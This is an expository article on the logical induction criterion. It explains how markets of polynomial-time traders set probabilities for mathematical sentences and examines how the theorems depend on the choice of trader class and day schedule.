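# The logical induction criterion and its dependence on the class of traders

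## Logical inductors and the traders they are tested against

The logical induction criterion is a standard for judging the probabilities a reasoner gives to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in *Logical Induction*, which treats each probability as a price. If a statement has probability 0.3, a share in it costs 30 cents and pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy and sell at the posted prices. The prices meet the criterion if no trading strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time (roughly, without the computing time growing too fast) makes unlimited profit from them at limited risk. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *Stuff That’s Happened*, described the set-up as a marketplace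 for "mathematical truth futures". A recent survey, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still gives the criterion in the same form, including the limit to polynomial-time traders.

Prices that no fast trader can exploit may still be exploitable by a slower, more thorough one, so the choice of traders determines what the reasoner must get right and what it may get wrong forever.

### Uncertainty about a digit of pi

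Asked to bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi, most people would give each of the ten candidates a probability of about one tenth. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) uses this example to introduce the subject in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. The definition of pi determines the digit, so a person who knows the definition lacks only the time to work it out. One tenth seems a sensible answer even though mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi in the long run.

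*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with a computer whose program one knows. One can be unsure of its output because the input came from an unseen coin toss, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and one hasn't done the calculation. Someone has to look at the coin to settle the first doubt, but the second, which is logical uncertainty, can be settled by thinking, without any new observation.

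Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about what arithmetic can prove. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that φ is true. Then arithmetic proves φ, and so it also proves that 1+1=2 implies φ. By the law, φ must be at least as probable as 1+1=2. If the digit is not 7, the same argument applies to the negation of φ, and φ must have probability 0. So anyone who obeys the law must be certain, and correct, about whether the digit is 7 before doing any calculation. Yuan gives the general version, in which any assignment of probabilities that obeys the laws gives equivalent sentences equal probability. All the theorems of a theory are equivalent to one another given its axioms, so every theorem gets probability 1. No program can assign probabilities this way for arithmetic,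 because no program can sort all arithmetical sentences into the provable and the unprovable.

One could suspend the law until somebody has proved the implication, and there have been proposals along these lines since the philosopher Ian Hacking's in 1967. This removes the absurd certainty but leaves open the original question of what probability φ should have in the meantime.

### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

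The definitions start from a formal language and the set S of all its sentences. The language of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is sufficient. Its sentences can express Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that a certain program outputs 0 on a certain input, or, in an example from Levine, the claim that an opposing program will cooperate in a game.

A *market* is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day, where a pricing gives every sentence in S a rational number between 0 and 1. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, a share in φ costs 75 cents on day n, which represents the reasoner's belief that φ is 75 per cent likely to be true. The model uses days because reasoning takes time. Anyone can see at once that "1+1 is even" is true, but they would have to count the ones in a long sum. To distinguish what a reasoner has concluded from what she could conclude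 with more effort, Garrabrant and colleagues have her record her beliefs each day, as if adding a column to a spreadsheet.

A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains the theorems proved by day n. In the paper's standard example, Dₙ is the set of theorems of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The process is like a database to which mathematicians slowly submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner sees the database and tries to predict which theorems will be added.

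A *world* is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all the sentences in S. A world is *plausible* on day n if it obeys propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. PC(Dₙ) is the set of these worlds, and it shrinks as the list of theorems grows. Plausibility is a weak condition. It rules out any world that makes both φ and not-φ true from the first day, but propositional logic treats equations and sentences like "for every x, ..." as single units, without using their internal structure. So there can be a plausible world in which every number has some property and the number 5 lacks it, until the deductive process reveals the sentence that connects the two claims. Similarly, "1+1=2" can be false in a plausible world until it appears among the theorems.

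### Traders

A *trading strategy* for day n is an expression of the form

T = c + ξ₁φ₁ + … + ξₖφₖ

in which the φs are sentences, each ξ is the number of shares to buy (a negative number means selling), and c is the cash that changes hands, c = −(ξ₁Pₙ(φ₁) + … + ξₖPₙ(φₖ)). Someone who buys three shares of φ at 40 cents and sells two of ψ at 30 cents pays out 60 cents on balance, and the record of the trade is −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. At the prices of the day on which it happens, every trade is worth exactly zero. A trader can come out ahead only if the prices later move or the deductive process rules out some of the worlds in which the trade was a bad one.

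The ξs are formulas that may use any price up to and including day n, together with rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the maximum of two quantities, and a form of division that never divides by less than 1. For example, max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)) compares the price of φ on day 6 with the price of ψ on day 7. If those prices were 50 and 20 cents, the order is for 0.3 of a share, and if φ was cheaper there is no order. These formulas are all continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the order. A *trader* is a sequence T₁, T₂, T₃, … of such strategies, one for each day.

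Without continuity the scheme would break down, because some sentences are about the market itself. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents". A discontinuous trader could buy χ at any price under 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. It would win at every price, since χ is true whenever it buys and false whenever it sells, and there would be no price at which it stopped trading. A continuous trader can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it orders nothing. For example, a trader that orders 0.5 − Pₙ(χ) shares orders none at 50 cents. Continuity restricts traders only slightly, since they can replace any sharp threshold with an arbitrarily steep ramp. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret it as a limit on precision, since a trader can't see prices to infinitely many decimal places.

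### Exploitation, and a market that prices 1+1=2 at 50 cents

To find out how a trader is doing on day n, add up all its trades so far and value the result in some plausible world W, counting one dollar for each share in a sentence that is true in W. This gives a number, W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), the trader's net worth according to W. The trader *exploits* the market relative to the deductive process if the set

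{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W in PC(Dₙ) }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Over all days and all plausible worlds, the losses stay within some fixed sum while the gains pass every fixed sum.

In the paper's example, a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Suppose, for illustration, that the theorem enters the deductive process on day 10. The trader's account, in dollars, is then as follows.

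| Day | Shares held | Cash spent | Net worth in the worst plausible world | Net worth in the best plausible world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.50 | −4.50 | +4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.00 | +5.00 | +5.00 |
| 11 | 11 | 5.50 | +5.50 | +5.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.00 | +50.00 | +50.00 |

For the first nine days the trader could lose money, because some plausible worlds still make "1+1=2" false, and its shares are worthless in those worlds. On day 10 those worlds are ruled out and every share is worth a dollar. From then on the trader gains 50 cents a day without risk. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and has no upper bound, so it exploits the market. If the theorem appears on day t instead, the most the trader can lose is (t − 1)/2 dollars, which may be large but is fixed.

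In two variants of this example, the trader does not exploit the market. In the first, the market corrects its price to a full dollar on day 11 and keeps it there. The trader keeps its 5 dollars but earns nothing more, and this would not be exploitation even if it had made 5 million. In the second, the theorem is never proved. The worst case in the table then keeps falling by 50 cents a day, so the trader's risk has no limit.

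A trader can exploit a market even if PA never proves any sentence it buys. Suppose that PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase. Gains also count if they occur in only some plausible worlds. Now suppose that PA cannot refute some sentence φ, and that the price of φ falls towards zero. A trader that buys one share at no more than 50 cents, one at no more than 25, one at no more than 12.5 and so on spends at most a dollar in total, while its number of shares grows without limit. Worlds in which φ is true always remain plausible, and in those worlds the trader's net worth also grows without limit.

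### Where the class of traders enters

A market P satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process D if no efficiently computable trader exploits P relative to D. A market that satisfies this criterion is a *logical inductor* over D.

The criterion specifies the class of traders only through the words "efficiently computable". The definitions of a world, a trader and exploitation do not involve speed. The market and the deductive process must be computable, but there is no limit on how long they take to compute, so a reasoner can meet the criterion while using far more computing time than any of the traders it is tested against. Replacing "efficiently computable" with some other class would still give a well-defined criterion.

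In the paper, a sequence is efficiently computable if some program, given n, outputs the nth item in a number of steps that is at most a polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. Running time is measured against the day number n itself (equivalently, the length of n written as a row of n strokes), whereas complexity theorists normally measure it against the length of the input, which for one million is only seven digits. On day one million, a trader that uses n² steps can take a trillion of them. It can therefore easily factor n by dividing by every number up to the square root of n, which on that day takes at most a thousand divisions. Factoring an arbitrary n-digit number this way can need about 10^(n/2) divisions, and nobody knows a method for ordinary computers that stays within a polynomial in n.

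The same is true of the digits of pi. Well-known algorithms compute the first n digits in time polynomial in n, so on day n a trader can calculate the nth digit and bet on it. A digit too late for the trader to calculate that day must lie much further out, for example at position 10ⁿ. The paper's examples use the digit at the position given by the Ackermann function of n, which outgrows every fixed tower of exponentials.

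The time limit applies to writing down the day's strategy. A strategy is a formula with symbols for the prices, so the trader doesn't have to compute them, however slow the market's program is. Each trader can have its own polynomial limit. The class therefore includes traders that take n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n as well as those that take n², although no computer on Earth could run an n¹⁰⁰ trader through even the first few days.

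Garrabrant and colleagues write that their framework is "not wedded to this definition", which limits traders to polynomial time. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster, and a looser one would give smarter inductors that run slower. They say they use polynomial time because it has convenient closure properties. For example, feeding one polynomial-time computation into another gives a computation that also runs in polynomial time.

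### What exists, and what counts as timely

The main theorem of the paper is that for any deductive process D, there is a computable market that satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to D. The market can be chosen to have only finitely many non-zero prices on each day, so that the reasoner can write down all her beliefs. It follows that there is a logical inductor for every theory whose axioms a program can list, including PA and the usual axioms of set theory. The proof gives an explicit algorithm that sets each day's prices so that a suitable combination of all the efficiently computable traders has nothing to gain. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the paper presents it as a theoretical model.

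Most of what the paper goes on to prove about logical inductors has to do with learning *in a timely manner*. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences and p₁, p₂, p₃, … an efficiently computable sequence of rational numbers, thought of as the right probabilities. A market assigns the ps to the φs in a timely manner if for every ε > 0 there is a day N such that

|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N.

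This condition applies to the diagonal of the reasoner's spreadsheet, which has a row for each sentence of the sequence and a column for each day. The price of the nth sentence must be nearly right by day n, with an error that goes to zero as n grows.

The first theorem about such learning is that if all the φs are provable, a logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though PA can't prove that it does so on every input. Let φₙ be the sentence that it does so on input n. Each φₙ is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program, but the deductive process may take an astronomical number of days to prove it. If the market kept pricing these sentences below 1 − ε, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect a dollar, and buy another, making at least ε each time and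 never risking more than a dollar. This trader would exploit the market however long the waits were, because the criterion sets no time limit on exploitation. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 1 long before the proofs come in.

Checking the nth sentence on day n is a rather arbitrary choice, as "Logical Induction" acknowledges, but it makes little difference for polynomial-time traders. The sequences φ₂, φ₄, φ₆, … and φ₁, φ₄, φ₉, … are efficiently computable too, so a logical inductor must also learn the pattern at a rate of two sentences a day, or fast enough to have the sentence at position n² right by day n. This argument relies on the closure properties of polynomial time.

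Learning "in a timely manner" is a weaker property than it sounds. The definition puts no limit on how large N may be, so a market can meet it even if it misprices each of the first billion sentences.

The restriction to polynomial-time traders is open to dispute. If "Logical Induction" is right that polynomial time is a convenience, it should be possible to replace it without losing anything important. It isn't obvious that this is possible, because a logical inductor learns much of what it does because some trader in the class would otherwise make money. If the choice does matter, it is unclear whether anyone can justify one class over its neighbours or whether every choice is equally arbitrary. Some people also doubt that a reasoner with limited computing power should aim to be impossible to exploit, whatever the class of traders, since the criterion ignores any finite loss and sets no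 deadline for the prices to become good.

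## The view that polynomial time is only a convention

Garrabrant and colleagues treat polynomial time as a convenient cutoff. Their proofs support this view better than the couple of sentences they write in its defense, because many of the proofs use traders that need far less computation than the criterion allows.

### Cheap traders and the prices a market settles on

Some theorems about logical inductors concern only the limit price P∞(φ), the price on which the market settles for a sentence φ. By the convergence theorem, every sentence has a limit price. The coherence theorem establishes that these prices obey the laws of probability: theorems get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the prices of φ and ψ if the theory proves that they cannot both be true. Non-dogmatism means that a limit price is above 0 unless the theory refutes the sentence, and below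 1 unless the theory proves it. The proofs describe traders that would exploit any market that lacked one of these properties, so one can check how much computing those traders do.

The traders used to prove coherence do almost no computation. Suppose PA proves φ but the price of φ settles below 1 − ε. Then from some day s onwards, φ is true in every plausible world and still costs less than 1 − ε. The trader does nothing until day s and then buys one share of φ a day, gaining at least ε each day without risk. Garrabrant and colleagues put the time needed to write the order for day n at O(log n), which means at most a fixed multiple of the number of digits in n. The trader only has to compare n with s and write an order of a fixed form, in which n labels the day's price.

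Nobody has to work out what s is, because the class contains a trader for every starting day. No trader in the class can exploit a logical inductor, including the one that starts on day s. If s has a million digits, that trader's program is longer, but only by a fixed amount.

Non-dogmatism takes more computation. As in the earlier example of a sentence that PA can't refute, the trader buys one share of φ at no more than 2⁻ᵏ dollars for each k = 1, 2, 3, …, but the days when the price is low enough can't all be built into it. To keep its strategy continuous, it starts buying a share when the price drops below 2⁻ᵏ and completes the purchase by the time the price is below half of that. On day n, for every k and every day since day k, the trader writes out again a formula for the fraction of a share it bought, and each formula contains a sum over the earlier fractions. That makes about n³/6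 terms, roughly 167 million on day 1,000, with labels of about log n digits, which agrees with the O(n³ log n) running time that the paper gives.

The trader can run in even less time if it uses the same strategy only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. This still works because if the price of φ tends to zero, it also tends to zero along those days. On day n = 2ᵐ the trader then has only m days of history to write out, and its running time drops to about m⁴, or (log n)⁴. A class of traders far weaker than the polynomial-time ones would therefore still keep the price of an irrefutable sentence from tending to zero.

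To enforce convergence, a trader can't check prices only on powers of two, since a price could stay constant on those days and vary widely in between. If the price of φ keeps falling below p − ε and rising above p + ε, the trader has to check it every day, buying at the low prices and selling at the high ones. It also has to track how many shares it holds. Otherwise it might buy ten shares on consecutive days and sell them, then a hundred, then a thousand, and its risk would grow without limit even though it profited from every batch. The trader in the proof never holds more than one share, and its strategy for day n consists of 3n + 2 short definitions.

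Other proofs need facts that a polynomial-time trader can't work out on the day. One trader, for example, must know which of its earlier bets the deductive process has already settled, so that it never has more than one share's worth of open bets. Checking whether the theorems revealed by day m settle a sentence may require trying every combination of truth values for their parts, which can take far longer than the trader's time limit. So on day n the trader runs the check for each day m up to n and stops each attempt after n steps, for O(n²) steps in all. Suppose the theorems settle φ on day 40 but the check takes a billion steps. The trader then finds out on day one billion that φ was settled on day 40. It may close a bet late but never too early, and the delay doesn't prevent exploitation, which has no deadline. By the same method, for any computation that halts, some polynomial-time trader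 can eventually use the result.

By waiting in this way, traders can even enforce a standard that no program can compute. The universal semimeasure, from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, gives a weight M(σ) to every finite string σ of zeros and ones, with higher weights for strings that short programs produce. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that the axioms do not mention, and show that the sentence "these bits begin with σ" has a limit price of at least C·M(σ), where C is a single positive constant for all strings σ. M is uncomputable, but it has approximations A(σ, n) that never exceed M(σ), tend to it as n grows, and can be computed in time polynomial in n and the length of σ. The proof uses a family of traders, the kth of which buys shares in a string when the price is below 1/(2(k + 1)) of the current approximation. This trader spends at most a dollar,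 and if no constant C worked, it would be ahead by at least k dollars in some plausible world. A logical inductor's prices cannot allow this for every k, so some C must work.

A larger class of traders would not change these theorems about the limit, nor would it provide a computable bound on how long prices take to converge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a logical inductor over a theory like PA, no computable function gives, for each provable φ and each ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. Anyone with such a function could decide which sentences are provable. They would search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for some ε and some day after the one the function gives on which the price is at most 1 − ε. One of the two searches must succeed, because an unprovable sentence has a limit price below 1. An inductor that withstands a larger class also withstands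 the polynomial-time traders, so the same result applies to it.

### An exponential-time inductor inside a polynomial-time one

Scott Garrabrant proved that keeping only certain days of an ordinary logical inductor gives an exponential-time inductor, meaning a market that no exponential-time trader exploits. An exponential-time trader takes at most c·2^(n^c) steps on day n, for some constant c. The days kept are those of the form 2^(2^n), which are days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. If P is a logical inductor over a deductive process D, then the market with prices P₄, P₁₆, P₂₅₆, … is an exponential-time inductor over the deductive process D₄, D₁₆, D₂₅₆, ….

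To prove it, suppose that some exponential-time trader E exploits the thinned market, and build a trader F for the original one. On day N, F checks whether N = 2^(2^n) for some n. If so, F computes E's order for day n and places it; otherwise, F orders nothing. Where E's formulas refer to the thinned market's price on day i, F substitutes the original market's price on day 2^(2^i), which is the same number.

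F has enough time for this. E takes at most c·2^(n^c) steps. For any c, 2^n eventually outgrows n^c, so 2^(n^c) is eventually smaller than N = 2^(2^n). A large enough constant covers the few early days when it is larger, so F's running time stays below a polynomial in N.

F also makes the same money as E. On the days when F trades, it has the same holdings as E and faces the same plausible worlds. Between those days, its holdings stay the same and the set of plausible worlds can only shrink, so no new losses can appear. F's net worth is therefore bounded below but not above, which makes F a polynomial-time trader that exploits P. But P is a logical inductor, so E cannot exist.

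The table shows how this works out for a trader that takes 2^(n²) steps.

| Day n of the thinned market | Day 2^(2^n) of the original market | Steps the trader takes, 2^(n²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 | 512 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 33,554,432 |
| 6 | 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 | 68,719,476,736 |

On the third day of the thinned market, the trader needs more steps than the number of the corresponding day in the original market, but by the fifth day it needs less than a hundredth of that number. A trader that takes 2^(n¹⁰) steps stays below the original day's number only from day 59 of the thinned market onward, and the number of the corresponding original day has more than 10¹⁷ digits.

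The proof for exponential time also works for any class of traders whose running times all eventually stay below one computable function, with a sparser choice of days. This excludes the class of all computable traders, because no computable function outgrows all of their running times. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a companion result for theories. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. If on each day n one conditions a logical inductor on the first n axioms of an efficiently computable list, the result is a logical inductor for the theory with those axioms added, provided that the theory is consistent. So, starting from a single market over bare logic, conditioning gives inductors for PA and for set theory, and skipping days gives inductors for much larger classes of traders. If one market already contains all of these inductors,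 the choice of class in the definition seems hardly worth arguing about.

### Sentence n on day n, or on day n²

The schedule for timely prices, with sentence n due on day n, is arbitrary too, but polynomial time makes the choice harmless. If writing down φₙ takes nᶜ steps, writing down the sentence at position n² takes (n²)ᶜ = n²ᶜ steps, which is still polynomial in n. So a theorem about timely prices also covers the faster schedule, where the sentence at position n² is due on day n.

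The argument would fail with a limit of n² steps, because a sequence that takes n² steps would turn into one that takes n⁴. If squaring the schedule is not to matter, a class of time limits that includes linear time must also include n², n⁴, n⁸ and so on, and every polynomial eventually lies below one of these. Polynomial time is therefore the smallest class that includes linear time and is unaffected by squaring the schedule. Exponential time, with its limits of the form 2^(n^c), is also unaffected.

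Checking prices later than day n does no harm either. Suppose the probabilities pₙ form an efficiently computable sequence, and the gap between pₙ and the limit price of φₙ shrinks to zero as n grows. Then the largest gap between pₙ and the price of φₙ on any day from n onwards also shrinks to zero, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call the persistence of knowledge. For large n, the price of φₙ is therefore close to pₙ on every day from n to n².

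### A larger class on a slower clock

Garrabrant's theorem works in one direction only. Suppose we keep a logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, and on every other day set all prices to 0 if the day is odd and to 1 if it is even. The thinned market, which consists of the untouched days, is unchanged, so it is still an exponential-time inductor. But the full market never converges, and a simple trader can exploit it by buying a share for nothing on an odd day and selling it for a dollar the next day, skipping pairs that include an untouched day. Between the fourth and fifth days of the thinned market, there are 4,294,901,759 days of worthless prices. Good behaviour on the thinned days therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

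The theorem's exponential-time traders are also less powerful than they sound. In the standard deductive process, day N brings all theorems with proofs of up to N characters. By the fifth day of the thinned market, that includes every theorem with a proof of up to 4.29 billion characters. The trader in the table has 33.6 million steps that day, which isn't enough even to read the longest of those proofs. An ordinary polynomial-time trader in the original market, with a limit of N² steps, has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps on the corresponding day. The first trader counts as exponential only because each day of the thinned market covers so many days of the original.

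A definition of a logical inductor fixes both how much traders can compute by day n and how many theorems the deductive process has revealed by then. Garrabrant's theorem allows one to increase the first by increasing the second. But suppose someone keeps the original schedule, with proofs of n characters on day n, and wants prices that no exponential-time trader can exploit. This demand is stronger than the original criterion, and a polynomial-time inductor doesn't meet it just because one can skip days. So one still has to choose a schedule, in place of a class of traders. Having the reasoner compete with everyone as fast as itself doesn't avoid the choice either. *Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* proves a related theorem, which rules out in general a predictor with running time O(f(n)) that does as well, up to a constant factor, as all the others with that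 limit.

### The results that depend on the clock

The limit theorems still hold when the days are renumbered. If a market converges, its prices on days 4, 16, 256 and so on converge to the same values as its prices on all days. A statement about P∞ therefore has the same truth value under either numbering, but a statement about the price of φₙ on day n may not.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede something close to this view when they consider linear-time traders. They write that the method of induction would stay the same, but that the market "would not satisfy all the same desirable properties". They don't list the properties at risk there, but the timely results are likely candidates, because efficient computability is among their conditions.

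The theorem that the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1 when every φₙ is provable covers only sequences that a program can write down in polynomial time. For a sequence that takes exponential time to write down, Garrabrant's theorem guarantees only that the price of φₙ is nearly right by day 2^(2^n) of the original market. For n = 6, that is day 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 instead of day 6. The same restriction applies to the theorem that the prices of mutually exclusive and exhaustive sentences add up to nearly 1 on day n, and to its generalisation to other linear relationships between truth values. Persistence of knowledge also depends on the polynomial-time limit, since the probabilities pₙ have to be efficiently computable.

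In other results, the class of traders affects how often the market can learn from an answer. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's prices have no lasting bias on a series of questions if the questions are far enough apart for a polynomial-time machine to work out each answer before the next question comes up. Exponential-time traders could work out the answers sooner, so the questions could be closer together.

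The choice of trader class matters most for sequences of sentences whose truth values look random. A logical inductor prices such sentences at the frequency with which they are true, but whether a sequence counts as random depends on which patterns the traders can detect. For example, if polynomial-time traders can find no pattern in the digits of pi at positions 2ⁿ, an ordinary logical inductor should price "the digit at position 2ⁿ is a 7" at about 0.1 on day n. An exponential-time trader can calculate that digit the same day, so an exponential-time inductor on the original schedule would have to price the sentence close to 0 or 1.

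## Stronger and weaker classes of trader, and what they cost

The algorithm in "Logical Induction" gives an exponential-time inductor on the original schedule if the list of traders it starts from is replaced. Other lists give inductors for many other classes, smaller and larger. The classes differ greatly in which patterns the prices must reflect by day n and in how long the prices take to compute.

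### What the construction asks of a class

The algorithm has three parts. Budgeter limits what each trader can lose, TradingFirm combines the limited traders into one, and MarketMaker sets prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

The logical induction algorithm starts from a computable list in which every trader of the class appears at least once. For polynomial-time traders, Garrabrant and colleagues make the list by pairing every program with every polynomial. They can't select the polynomial-time programs directly, because no general procedure can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, or even whether it halts. The entry for program M and polynomial f runs M on day n for at most f(n) steps. If M has printed a valid strategy by then, the entry uses it, and otherwise it makes no trades. Every entry is therefore a polynomial-time trader, and every program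 that runs in polynomial time is paired with some polynomial that gives it enough steps.

Simply adding these traders together would not work. If one trader made a dollar a day and another lost a dollar a day, their sum would break even, and the first trader could keep profiting forever at prices that gave the sum no profit. Budgeter therefore makes copies of each trader, with budgets of 1, 2, 3, … dollars. A copy with budget b places the same orders as the original, scaled down where necessary so that it can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. Once the original's net worth has fallen to −b or lower in some plausible world, the copy stops trading permanently.

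Suppose a trader's first order is for four shares in a sentence at 50 cents each, which could lose 2 dollars. The copy with a budget of 1 dollar buys two shares, and all the others buy four. From the next day on, the copies with budgets of 1 and 2 dollars don't trade, even if the deductive process later proves the sentence. This doesn't matter for the proof, because a trader that exploits the market keeps its losses within some fixed sum, and its copies with budgets larger than that sum trade exactly as it does.

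TradingFirm runs a copy of the kth trader for each budget b, weights that copy's orders by 2^(−k−b), and adds up the results. Only the first n traders take part on day n, and the copies whose budgets are too large to matter that day all place the same order, so the sum is finite. The firm can lose at most 2 dollars, because the copy with budget b loses at most b, and b·2^(−k−b) sums to 2 over all k and b. But if some copy makes unlimited profit, the firm's fixed share of that profit is also unlimited, so the firm exploits the market. Therefore, if the firm can't exploit the market, no trader on the list can.

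MarketMaker then has to find such prices. The firm's order is still a formula in the day's unknown prices. One rule raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and keeps it between 0 and 1 (Fletcher, 2017, *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*). Because the orders are continuous in the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm orders nothing, except that it may buy at a dollar or sell at zero, and neither trade can make a profit in any world.

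If budgets don't limit the traders, the firm's order is the weighted sum of their orders. Suppose the first trader on the list orders 0.9 − P shares of a sentence with price P, the second orders 0.3 − P, and nobody else trades. Their total weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so the firm orders 0.525 − 0.75P shares. It orders nothing when the price is 0.7, which is the weighted average of 0.9 and 0.3.

Some prices at the fixed point may be irrational, so MarketMaker tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in every world. Over all days, the firm then gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. MarketMaker must check each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences in the order, which is about 1.07 billion combinations for 30 sentences.

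This construction doesn't depend on polynomial time. It needs only a computable list of traders, each of which produces a continuous order (possibly an empty one) every day. MarketMaker on its own uses no theorems, yet it sets prices that a given trader can't exploit relative to any deductive process. Theorems affect the prices only through the budgets, which depend on which worlds are still plausible, and through traders that derive theorems themselves.

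A longer list weakens the guarantee for the traders already on it. If the kth trader's losses never reach b dollars, it wins less than 3·2^(k+b) dollars from day k on, because the firm gains less than 1 dollar and loses at most 2. For the twentieth trader and b = 1, the cap is about 6.3 million dollars. If adding traders moves that trader to fortieth place, the cap rises to about 6.6 trillion dollars.

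### A market must compute more than its traders

Any polynomial-time program that sets market prices can be exploited by some polynomial-time trader, because the trader can bet on sentences about the market's own prices. For each n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If a program computes the market's prices in polynomial time, a polynomial-time trader can run that program on day n to find the price of χₙ. If the price is below 50 cents, χₙ is true and the trader buys a share; otherwise χₙ is false and it sells one. The trader gains at least 50 cents per share at any price. For example, it gains 52 cents by buying at 48 cents and 50 cents by selling at 50 cents.

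The definition of a trader allows this strategy, although it excluded the discontinuous trader that bought below 50 cents and sold above. That trader's order was a formula with a jump in it, so whether it bought or sold depended on a price that the market had yet to set. The new trader works out the price beforehand and submits either "buy one share" or "sell one share". Neither order has a price in its formula, so each is a constant and therefore continuous.

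The trader also has to keep its risk bounded. PA proves the output of any computation that halts, so the deductive process eventually settles whether χₙ is true. Like the earlier traders that wait for each bet to settle, this one never has more than one bet open. An open bet can lose at most 50 cents, and every settled bet has gained at least 50 cents, so after k settled bets the trader's net worth is at least (k − 1)/2 dollars in every plausible world, even with another bet open. The trader therefore exploits the market, so the market isn't a logical inductor.

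Adding a time limit to the trader gives a stronger result. The trader runs the market's program for n^c steps and places no bet if the program hasn't finished. If the program finishes in time on infinitely many days, the trader makes infinitely many bets and still exploits the market, contradicting the criterion. So for every c, computing the price of χₙ takes more than n^c steps on all but finitely many days.

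No logical inductor can run in polynomial time, however it is implemented. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* points out that simulating a prediction market with all the polynomial-time traders in it is not the only way to obtain a logical inductor, although for every logical inductor, some prediction market produces the same prices. A cleverer implementation might be far faster than the brute-force search.

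Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for χₙ on day n tends to 50 cents. The same holds for thresholds other than 50 cents. For example, the day-n price of the sentence "my price on day n is below 80 cents" tends to 80 cents. The price comes so close to the threshold that no polynomial-time trader can tell which side it will fall on, although anyone with enough computing power to calculate the price precisely could.

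*Against a Universal Trading Strategy* (2026) makes a related argument in the opposite direction. For any computable trading algorithm, it uses a diagonal construction to produce a market environment that adapts to the algorithm and defeats it. MarketMaker defeats TradingFirm in the same way, and in both cases the winner is the side that can compute what the other will do.

The argument works for any class of traders in which, whenever f(n) is an allowed time limit, n·f(n) is too, up to a polynomial. The trader needs the extra time because it must repeat the calculations of all the earlier days to know which bets it has already made. Exponential time meets this condition, so an inductor that withstands exponential-time traders must be slower than 2^(n^c) for every c. Under a fixed limit of n² steps, which doesn't meet the condition, a trader has about n steps to repeat each of the n days'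 calculations, so the argument rules out only markets that set a price in about n steps. The theorem on predictors that can't dominate their own complexity class shows that a fixed limit still doesn't remove the problem.

The bound comes only from the need to price φₙ well by day n. Any logical inductor can be slowed down so that on day n it posts the most recent price list it could finish computing in n steps. The slowed market takes about n steps on day n. It has the same limit prices as the original, so it keeps convergence, coherence, non-dogmatism and all the other theorems about the limit. But if each list has only finitely many non-zero prices, as in the paper's algorithm, the list posted on day n may be one that the original produced before it gave φₙ a non-zero price. The slowed market then prices φₙ at zero on day n, even when every φₙ is a theorem.

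### No list contains every computable trader

The construction fails for the largest class, which contains every trader that a program can compute in any finite time. The first step is to list the traders in the class, and no program can do that.

Suppose that a program did list them as T¹, T², T³, …, each producing an order every day. Define a trader U that, on day n, computes Tⁿ's order and orders one share more of "1+1=2" than Tⁿ does. U always finishes, since each Tⁿ does, so U is a computable trader. But for every n, U differs from Tⁿ on day n, so U isn't on the list.

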